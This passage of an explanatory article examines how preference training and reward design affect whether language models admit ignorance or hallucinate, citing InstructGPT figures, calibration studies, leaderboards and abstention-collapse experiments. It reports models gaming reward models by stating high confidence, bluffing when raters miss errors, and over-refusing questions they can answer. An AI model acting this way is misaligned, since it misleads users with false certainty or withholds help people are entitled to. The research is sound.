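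Both steps adjust the same parameters, so the model can become more likely to abstain on the first question and less likely on the second only if its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a question, differs between them. Training strengthens the link between that difference and the choice of reply, and nobody has to specify the difference or which questions produce it. Over thousands of questions, the effects of differences peculiar to one question mostly cancel out, while the link to a difference that regularly separates wrong answers from right ones grows stronger. If a new question produces the same kind of activity as the composer question, the model will tend to abstain on it too.

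A model probably has a confidence signal that rewards can use before this training begins. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemma 27B predicts when it abstains, even without an instruction about how confident it should be.

Experiments by Kang and colleagues support the idea that learned abstention carries over to new questions. Their scoring did not indicate which questions were familiar, yet the model abstained on unfamiliar questions held out from training. However, the held-out questions came from the same collections as the training questions. Kang and colleagues also say their explanation covers entirely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar.

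Terven and colleagues trained a copy of the model Qwen3-14B to judge whether an answer was right, given only the question and the proposed answer, but it worked less well on a different collection of questions. On new questions from TriviaQA, the collection it had trained on, filtering with this judge let through answers to 31% of questions, and 15% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own estimates let through 20%, of which 23% were wrong. On NQ-Open, a different collection, the judge beat the filter but still scored worse than always abstaining. Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself by reinforcement learning in four ways, using short runs of 504 questions each, and none of the changes they compared produced a consistent gain.

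### Questions about later events

The same reasoning should extend to events after the cutoff, though this is an inference from how the training works, not an experimental result. Raters work after the pretraining text ends, so a rater comparing replies in July 2026 from a model with an April 2026 cutoff can look up who won an election in June. One reply may invent a result, another may claim the vote has not happened yet, and a third may abstain. A rater who checks should prefer the third. Because the model has almost no chance of getting the details right, abstaining will receive a higher reward than answering under any scheme that penalizes errors.

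A model need not decline every question about the present. Most countries still have the same leader two months after a model's cutoff. If the last leader the model knows of has a 95% chance of still being in office, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, even at a threshold of 0.75. That chance falls as the months pass, so the best reply to the same question changes while the model is in use. A reply that names the leader "as of April 2026" stays true even if the leader later changes, and raters may prefer it to both a bare name and an abstention.

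The reward model is less able than the raters to judge answers about events after the cutoff. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers often build it from the chatbot's own supervised version, by adding a layer that outputs a single number. Such a reward model was trained on the same pretraining text as the chatbot, so it has the same gap after April. It may learn a few new facts from the comparisons, but Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts slowly, and the comparisons would cover only events that people happened to ask about. Given two invented election results, it usually can't tell which is closer to the truth.

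The reward model can rank an abstention above both results without knowing which is correct. It only has to learn that specific claims tend to lose comparisons when a question has certain general features, such as a date after the spring of 2026, words like "latest", or a name about which the model has stored very little. The chatbot then learns to abstain when those features are present.

The reward model could also learn to reward invented answers. Kang and colleagues trained some reward models on data in which every answer to an unfamiliar question was true, and others on data in which every such answer was false. On new unfamiliar questions, the first kind gave high scores and the second gave low scores, whether or not the answer was true. If the comparisons about later events contain only the chatbot's own replies, most specific claims will be false, and the reward model should learn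 to score them low. But developers may add replies written by people or by a system with web search, which state recent facts correctly and are preferred in the comparisons. The reward model may then learn to favour confident details about recent events, including ones the chatbot makes up. Comparisons left over from an older model could instead teach the reward model to favour abstention on events covered by the new model's training data.

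Raters also can't ask about events that haven't happened yet. People may use a model for a year or more after its training ends, so most of the post-cutoff events they ask about won't have come up in training. Whether the model declines those questions depends on what it learned from the questions it saw in training.

### A date habit or a sense of ignorance

A model could learn either of two things from such training. It could learn a date habit, abstaining when a question mentions a late date or uses words that suggest recent news. Or it could learn to respond to signs of its own ignorance, abstaining when its internal activity resembles the activity that accompanied wrong answers in training. If the model can't answer any of the training questions with late dates, both approaches earn the same reward on those questions. They lead to different behavior on other questions, as the following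 cases show for a model with an April 2026 cutoff.

| Question | With a date habit | With a sense of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Who won a local election in June 2026? | Abstains | Abstains |
| Where will the 2028 Summer Olympics take place? | Abstains, although it knows | Answers "Los Angeles" |
| What was the title of a little-known researcher's 2003 dissertation? | Makes up a title | Abstains |
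| Who leads a country whose leader changed in June 2026? | Gives the old name | Gives the old name |

Neither works on the last question. It contains no date, and the model has a well-established answer that used to be right, so the model has no sign that it doesn't know the current answer. Telling the model today's date might help, because it could then refine its date habit by learning that answers about office-holders become less reliable as time passes.

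Further pretraining on newer text would also distinguish a sense of ignorance from a habit of declining based on dates. Once the model has learned the result of the June election, its sense of ignorance about it should fade, but a date-based habit could persist and make the model decline questions it can answer until more training removed the habit.

Whether a model learns to rely on dates alone or on something else should depend on the mix of training questions. A model that relies on dates alone loses reward on obscure questions about the distant past, because it invents answers to them. It also loses reward on questions about scheduled events, such as the Olympics, if it abstains whenever it sees a late date. If the training set contains few questions of either kind, training does little to teach the model anything beyond the dates. A model can also learn both, since training strengthens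 every signal that helps to predict the reward.

### An experiment with invented researchers

*Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, a blog post by a writer who goes by kalomaze, describes a small experiment that comes close to isolating a model's sense of what it doesn't know, because the questions do not depend on dates. The experiment used only one model, Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The questions were about either well-known researchers, chosen by Wikipedia page views, or invented ones. Before training, the model usually accepted that an invented researcher was real and made up details.

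The experiment used preference pairs, as RLHF does, but kalomaze constructed the preferences instead of collecting them from people:

1. For each kind of question, kalomaze generated ordinary replies and replies that began from a hidden note, which told the model to say that it did not recognise the name. The note was then deleted, leaving only the reply.
2. For invented researchers, the reply that expressed doubt counted as the better one. For real researchers, the informative reply did. A scorer could therefore not succeed by favouring doubt everywhere.
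3. A scorer learned to tell better replies from worse ones with the Bradley-Terry loss. It was a single linear layer of about 16 million parameters that read the internal activity of Qwen3-8B at one token and one layer. The model itself stayed frozen at this stage.
4. Reinforcement learning then trained the model against the scorer for about 300 steps.

On the constructed pairs, the scorer ranked the better reply first every time. The average gap in score was 1.73 points for real researchers and 1.38 for invented ones, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to preference probabilities of about 85% and 80%. The model therefore had the information needed to tell suitable doubt from unsuitable doubt before any reinforcement learning. In the successful run, it learned to question invented researchers on held-out prompts while still answering questions about real ones. In a single example, it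 also corrected a false claim in a prompt that was not about researchers, though it got an unrelated detail wrong.

In the first attempts, the model increasingly denied knowing real people as training went on. The training set contained unequal numbers of real and invented researchers, and the model could always gain by pushing its score higher. The successful run balanced the two groups and rewarded the model for matching the usual range of scores among the better replies instead of exceeding it. Because both changes were made together, we can't tell how much each contributed. We would expect the balance to matter, since p depends on the mix. If nine in ten unfamiliar-looking names in training are invented, then denying knowledge of all of them is right nine times in ten, and the rewards do little to teach the model to pick out the real ones.

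According to kalomaze, a graded score also removes the need for seeding in principle, because it can reward one reply for being slightly more doubtful than another, even if the model never abstains outright. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it, because Qwen3-8B invented details only most of the time and may already have produced some doubtful replies for training to strengthen.

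The experiment also included only famous researchers and invented ones, not real researchers whom few people have heard of. The model may therefore have learned to treat any name it doesn't recognise as invented. That would be correct for every invented person in the training set, but wrong for a scientist who became famous after the model's cutoff. The model might deny that the scientist exists as confidently as ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro.

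## Does training on human preferences make models admit ignorance in practice?

For the experiment with invented researchers, kalomaze built preferences that favoured doubt only where it was correct. Paid raters don't apply that rule so reliably, and training on their preferences has made models more truthful on some tests but more overconfident or more likely to make things up on others.

### The InstructGPT figures

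The earliest evidence concerns InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3 using the same three steps it later used for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the training, and OpenAI's announcement of the model, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives results for each stage.

| Stage | Replies with invented information (lower is better) | Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) |
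|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the base model | 41.4% | 22.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| After RLHF | 17.2% | 41.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the rate of invented information by four fifths, and RLHF then more than doubled that lower rate. Critics of Schulman's argument cite this result because he expected training on example answers to encourage hallucination and reinforcement learning to reduce it.

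But OpenAI took the first column of figures from customers' closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text or answering questions about it. Raters marked a hallucination when a reply contained information that wasn't in the supplied text. Goldberg had exempted such tasks from Schulman's argument because a model needs no stored facts to do them. The figures therefore don't contradict what Schulman said about knowledge, but they do show that preference training can make a model add information it has no basis for.

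TruthfulQA does test stored knowledge, and its results are in the order Schulman would predict. Supervised fine-tuning did not improve the score, while RLHF nearly doubled it. The smallest InstructGPT model was an exception and scored slightly lower than a GPT-3 model of the same size. However, the test targets common misconceptions that models pick up from human writing, so a model can score higher by no longer repeating them, without becoming more willing to admit ignorance.

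In a variant of the test that comes closer to measuring abstention, Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" when they were not certain of the answer. The RLHF models tended to give that reply instead of a confident falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this. So RLHF made the models better at abstaining when told to, which is a weaker result than abstaining unprompted. Ouyang and colleagues also report that InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions and sometimes missed false premises, so the training hadn't taught it when to be cautious.

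### Raters who miss errors

OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to write and rank replies for InstructGPT. When the goals of the training conflicted, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first in their rankings. OpenAI asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues give a harmful request as their example of a conflict, but the priority on helpfulness could also lead a rater to place a full answer above a frank "I don't know".

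A contractor ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model learned only which reply won each pair. Raters could also mark hallucinations in evaluations, but the reward model's loss has no term for these marks, so it did not distinguish an answer ranked lower for an invented fact from one ranked lower for bad writing.

We can work out how many errors raters must catch before abstaining earns more than bluffing. Suppose they choose an answer that looks right over an abstention 90% of the time, and always choose the abstention when they notice an error. If they notice a fraction q of errors, the abstention beats a wrong answer with probability

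q + 0.1 × (1 − q)

An abstention beats a wrong answer more than half the time only if raters catch more than 44% of errors. Below that rate, training rewards bluffing. If raters catch 60% of errors, the abstention wins 64% of the time, but answering still earns more reward on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above about 21%. Training would therefore still favor a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right.

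These percentages are illustrative, but q surely varies with the subject. A rater can look up last month's election result in seconds but may need an hour to find the title of an obscure dissertation. Raters are likely to miss more errors on obscure questions, which are also the ones a model most often gets wrong. Preference training may therefore be better at teaching models to decline questions about recent public events than questions about obscure facts.

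The reward model adds mistakes of its own. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other raters 70% of the time.

### Calibration before and after RLHF

In 2023, OpenAI published charts comparing GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions, measured as the probability it gave to each of the letters A to D, with how often it was right. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Kalai and colleagues reprint the charts in their 2025 paper.

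Reinforcement learning can have this effect even when every reward is accurate. Suppose that on a group of similar questions a model gives one answer letter a probability of 60% and another 40%, and that these figures match how often each letter is right. The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and β = 0.25. The formula for the best trade-off between reward and drift then raises the first letter's probability from 60% to 88%. Training has made the better answer more likely, as it should, but the answer's probability no longer matches its 60% chance of being right.

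The probabilities still carry information about uncertainty, however. A letter that started at 70% would rise to 98%, so the more reliable answer still has the higher probability. A model could in principle still use this difference to decide when to abstain, but a user who reads 98% as near certainty would be misled.

Chatbot users usually see a model's words, not its probabilities. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. They tested two small models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, before and after preference training. One was trained with PPO and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Before preference training, the scores were spread over a broad range. Afterwards, both models' scores clustered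 near the top.

Leng and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. On six sets of questions, ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but increased this error, so the models' stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

### Reward models that favour confidence

To find the cause, Leng and colleagues tested the scoring directly. They took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a collection in which one reply of each pair is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each reply. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores from 0 to 3. They then ran three comparisons on a PPO reward model and on a DPO model, which can also serve as a scorer:

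- The better reply with a high score against the same reply with a low score. Both scorers usually favoured the high score, which is reasonable for a good answer.
- The worse reply with a high score against the same reply with a low score. They again favoured the high score, though here low confidence was more appropriate.
- The better reply with a low score against the worse reply with a high score. The scorers chose the worse reply much more often than when neither reply had a confidence line.

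A chatbot trained against such a scorer can raise its reward just by claiming to be sure. The test doesn't show that human raters have the same bias. Preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the scorers may have learned to reward confident prose and generalized this to numbers. The experiment also left out abstentions, and a reward model that gives higher rewards for "Confidence: 9" might still rate "I don't know" above a confident made-up answer.

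Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this cut the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The second repair leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

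r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the reply without its confidence line, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a reply scores one point above average, claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and claiming 10% subtracts 0.8. For a reply one point below average, the signs reverse.

Neither repair needs an answer key. This makes both easier to apply but also limits them, because they treat a reply that people prefer, or that the reward model scores highly, as correct. If the reward model gave a high score to a fluent but made-up answer, training would also reward the chatbot for expressing confidence in it.

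### The errors that pretraining leaves

RLHF also starts from a model that already makes errors, and Kalai and colleagues calculate how many to expect. Their rule of thumb about birthdays that appear only once comes from a theorem about arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern and can't be worked out from other facts. Suppose a model learns from N statements of such facts, and s is the fraction of those statements whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text. With a probability of at least 99%,

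error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers, 364 for a birthday, and δ is the measure of miscalibration from their general bound.

The correction terms matter when there is little data. If s = 20% and δ = 0, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million statements and about 19% with a billion, which is close to the rule of thumb. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to about s, so the bound can't be much improved.

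They also explain why pretraining keeps δ small. The model gives some statements a probability above 1/|E|. If the total probability of these statements is too high or too low compared with the training text, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor, and rescaling the rest to match, would reduce the pretraining loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor is δ, so δ should be small once training has finished and such a change can no longer reduce the loss much.

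A model that seldom errs on arbitrary facts must therefore have a large δ. People who write about birthdays mostly state them, so later training has to move the model's output away from the text it learned to predict to make it abstain. Any training that succeeds in this will make the model somewhat less calibrated as measured by δ. This differs from the overconfidence that Leng and colleagues measured, because δ compares the model with its training text rather than with the truth.

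### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers don't fully train models to admit ignorance after pretraining because of the tests they use to compare models. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as grader and gives partial credit, but its instructions may still lead to a lower score for an abstention than for a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

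Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 64, despite making 36 false statements. Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero.

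Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each test question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and would explain that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, an error loses 9 points. Some national examinations have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in established tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because they expect developers to care more about these widely quoted scores than about a separate hallucination test.

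If a test didn't state its penalty for wrong answers, developers would have to guess how cautious their model should be, and different penalties would favour different models. When the penalty is stated, one model can be the best at every threshold by adjusting its caution to the instructions. Examiners can check this by comparing the model's answers and errors across thresholds, without asking it for a numerical confidence.

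The argument about incentives is sound as mathematics, but its link to RLHF is indirect. A test taken after training doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can encourage guessing only if developers choose data, rewards or finished models with the test score in mind. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) goes further and lists overconfidence after RLHF among the effects of right-or-wrong grading. But raters compare two replies rather than grade each one right or wrong, so they can prefer an abstention. The errors raters miss and the reward model's bias toward confidence would encourage bluffing even if every public test penalized errors.

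The tests of Moon's small models and of the four frontier models suggest that stating the penalty may also not be enough by itself. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that because their scheme has only three outcomes, it ignores how serious an error is and doesn't cover replies that hedge or leave out a doubtful detail. A long biography with one false date would count as an error, the same as one with ten.

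### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin and colleagues also dispute the claim that later training could remove hallucinations. They argue that every language model must hallucinate, however developers train it. In their main proof, they list all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's reply, and do the same for the second question and second model, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one question.

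The disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. This proof counts any reply that differs from the assigned answer, including "I don't know", while Kalai and colleagues count only false statements. They describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. Mohsin and colleagues nearly concede the point when they discuss the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no method can answer in every case. They write that a model must sometimes be wrong if it always answers such questions, and that it reveals its incompleteness if it declines one. Both results can be true, because no model can answer every question correctly, but the proof doesn't rule out a model that abstains where it would be wrong.

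### How often leading models guess

Some testers have adopted the kind of scoring Kalai and colleagues asked for. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, offers a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, with an option to decline. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, among the tests that make up its main ranking of models.

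AA-Omniscience asks factual questions about business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The formula leaves out the questions the model got right, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. A rate of 60% does not mean 60% of all its answers are false. The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Any two of these figures determine the full breakdown, which the table gives for three models, rounded to whole percentages.

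| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, earlier version of the test) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, but it still gave about six wrong answers for every question it declined, as calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rate in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones, and Carbon had the higher net score, 54 to 46.

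The newest OpenAI models still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. The lowest hallucination rate on the version 1.1 page is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A company can change this behaviour quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Those results came from the earlier version of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% on version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so its higher rate doesn't show that OpenAI's models have become worse since.

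A model can have a low rate without knowing much, and a program that always declined would score 0%. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Among larger models, xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record low of 22% in early 2026, although it was well behind the leaders in general ability, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. The test also doesn't measure over-abstention. Gemini 4 Carbon may have been able to answer some of the questions it declined, but the published figures don't show how many.

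Safety refusals can also distort such results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy was 93% when another Claude model answered the questions it had refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting these refusals as admissions of ignorance would greatly overstate how often the model admits it doesn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5.1 with a substitute model to answer the questions it refused, which should remove most of the distortion.

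Short factual questions also differ from much of what people ask. HalluHard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, uses three-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Models that reasoned for longer wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more chances to err. A model that has learned to decline a single question may still include doubtful details in a long reply.

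None of these scores isolates the effect of RLHF. Preference training of some kind is standard among leading developers, yet their models' hallucination rates range from 4% to well over 50%, so preference training alone doesn't determine the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may differ in pretraining text, size, example answers and the automatic checkers that supply reward, and any of these could have contributed to the fall from 92% to 51%. To measure the effect of human preferences, a developer would have to test the same model on the same questions immediately before and after that stage of training. OpenAI did nearly this for InstructGPT in 2022, and Leng and colleagues did it for small models in 2024, but the leaderboards compare only finished products.

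## Which rewards teach a model to abstain without silencing it?

Researchers can measure a reward's effect by training copies of one model with different rewards and testing them on the same questions. Several groups have done this for abstention since 2024. Most of their experiments replace human raters with an automatic grader that has an answer key. The grader catches errors that a rater might miss, so the results show what a model can learn from fairly accurate rewards. It may learn less from rewards based on human preferences.

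### Scoring replies against a group

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the kind of training that Terven and colleagues used. For each question, the model writes a group of replies, often eight. The grader gives each reply a reward r, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

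A positive advantage makes a reply more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every reply in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. PPO uses a second network, rather than a group of replies, to estimate how much reward to expect on a question.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a group of two replies, an abstention and a hallucination. Under a two-valued reward, a right answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1. Both replies earn −1, so both advantages are zero and training does not favour the abstention. Under a three-valued reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the two replies earn 0 and −1. Subtracting their average of −0.5 and dividing by their standard deviation of 0.5 gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the hallucination −1.

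The same reward of 0 discourages abstaining when most replies in the group are right, as with the question about the capital of Ecuador.

### What the three-valued reward achieved

Wei and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on factual questions from the CRAG dataset. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The last two contain questions that require combining several facts. They prompted the models to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. The table gives Llama's averages over the four datasets without retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

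| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| RLHF baseline | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 26% |
| RLKF baseline | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% | 42% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

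Wei and colleagues call the "wrong" column the hallucination rate. It is a share of all questions, unlike Artificial Analysis's measure of the same name.

With the two-valued reward, the model gave the most right answers but never abstained. TruthRL's three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half compared with prompting and lost about one right answer per hundred questions. R-Tuning, which relabels questions the model got wrong as "I don't know" before fine-tuning, made the model abstain almost as often as TruthRL did. But the model's remaining answers were no more reliable than before, so it had dropped right and wrong answers in roughly equal proportion.

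For Qwen, the three-valued reward reduced wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9% and right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the study, wrong answers fell less, from 28.6% to 21.0%, and right answers stayed at about 51%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, testing on CRAG with retrieved web pages. At rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's chance of being right is above 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, respectively. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again to +0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points.

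The grader mattered as much as the reward. In the main experiments, a language model graded each reply by comparing it with the reference answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced this grader with a fixed rule, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. Fixed rules tend to reject correct answers worded differently from the reference, so the model earns less reward for answering than it should.

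### What the two baselines were

The RLHF baseline is weak evidence about RLHF in general, although the model gave more wrong answers after that training than before it. Wei and colleagues cite the InstructGPT method for this baseline but do not describe its preference data or reward model. The effect also varied. Wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 35.3% on CRAG but rose on each of the other three sets, and with retrieved documents the average fell slightly. The 57.8% figure therefore shows only that, in one such run, the model's caution did not carry over to new question sets.

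RLKF stands for reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, kept the reward model and PPO of ordinary RLHF but built the preferences automatically. The model answers each training question several times, a program checks the answers, and the result determines which pair the reward model learns from:

- If every answer is right, the pair ranks a right answer above an abstention.
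- If only some are right, it ranks a right answer above a wrong one.
- If none is right, it ranks an abstention above a wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. Wrong answers fell from 59% to 12% of questions, and right answers fell from 36% to 32%. Their RLHF baseline, with a reward model trained only on general helpfulness data, still answered 41% of the questions wrong.

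They also tried a fixed reward of +1, 0 and −1 with PPO, which did worse than RLKF and left 32% wrong. Wei and colleagues found the opposite order with GRPO. The tasks and algorithms differ, so the two studies don't show whether a learned reward model or a fixed rule is better. RLKF tests the model's knowledge before reinforcement learning begins, so its preferences can become outdated, just as R-Tuning's labels do.

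### How a model learns to abstain on everything

The three-valued reward can also silence a model. *KARL* describes training Llama-3.1-8B with it on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions. Accuracy dropped early in every run, and at the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All its replies then earned 0, so every advantage was zero and training could no longer change its behaviour.

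*KARL* traces this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only errors and abstentions, which dominate early in training. Suppose a group holds one abstention, which earns 0, and seven wrong answers, which earn −1 each. The average reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the abstention's advantage is 2.65. If abstaining earned −0.9 instead, the advantage would still be 2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. Lowering the reward for abstaining therefore has no effect in these groups as long as it stays above the reward for an error.

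Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why the habit can spread to questions that the model answers well. Let s be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the internal score that sets it, so that s = σ(v). Training on that question pushes v by an amount proportional to

s × (1 − s) × [m − β × (v − v₀)]

where m is the average reward for answering, with abstention worth 0, and v₀ is the value of v before training. The second term in the brackets comes from the penalty for drifting, which should pull the model back towards its old behaviour. But both terms carry the factor s × (1 − s). It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand, so the pull back fades exactly when the model needs it.

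If each question had its own v, this would do little harm, because v would keep rising wherever m is positive. But questions share parameters in a neural network, so when answering loses reward on the average training question, training lowers a shared part of v, and the model also stops answering questions it knows. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which would look like steady improvement to a developer tracking it.

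According to this theory, a model risks being silenced when its average chance of being right is below the answering threshold. Results from Jha and colleagues fit this theory well. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, giving +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and testing four different rewards for abstaining. Before training, Granite (2 billion parameters) was right on 48% of the questions it chose to answer, and Qwen (4 billion) was right on 71%.

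| Reward for abstaining | Answering threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold passed 48%. Qwen's accuracy stayed above every threshold in the table, and its abstention rate rose gradually. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only about 100 test questions, but Granite's jump is too large to be noise.

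Che and colleagues tested the theory more directly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained it on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, and made it use its first token to choose between answering and refusing. They then measured how likely it was to answer 500 held-out questions of the easier kind. Within ten training steps, the median probability fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs, although the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right when forced to answer. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the harder questions only, the median stayed at 1.000, so it was the reward signal from the harder questions that had made the model refuse the easier ones.

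A 7-billion-parameter version collapsed just as fast and began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps, whereas Jha and colleagues trained for at most 500. However, Che and colleagues built their mixture to meet the theory's conditions and did not test refusals in a model's own words.

Group averaging can also undo some of a model's caution. Suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 0.75. Suppose also that the model has already become so cautious that a group contains seven abstentions and one answer. That answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9 points. Training therefore favors answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half, which brings back some of the errors that the heavier penalty was meant to prevent.

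TruthRL avoided both problems. Its penalty is 1 point, so its threshold is one half in any case. Che and colleagues suggest that its training data also did not meet their condition for collapse, because retrieved documents make the average reward for answering positive.

### Setting the reward by the model's success rate

KARL estimates during training whether each question lies within the model's knowledge. If at least one of the eight replies sampled for a question is right, KARL treats the question as answerable and gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for an error or an abstention. If none is right, it gives +1 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The estimate requires no extra replies, since GRPO already generates them, and it changes as the model's knowledge boundary shifts during training.

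Training runs in two stages of equal length. In the first, half of the questions use a simple reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Groups containing only errors and abstentions then produce no advantage, so they cannot push the model toward abstaining too often. The other half use the new reward, which keeps the model abstaining on some questions. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward, which turns the remaining errors into abstentions. When every first-stage question used the simple reward, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore the behavior. Without a first stage, Llama got 36.0% of Natural Questions right, compared with 42.7% for the full method.

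The table compares the rewards on Natural Questions.

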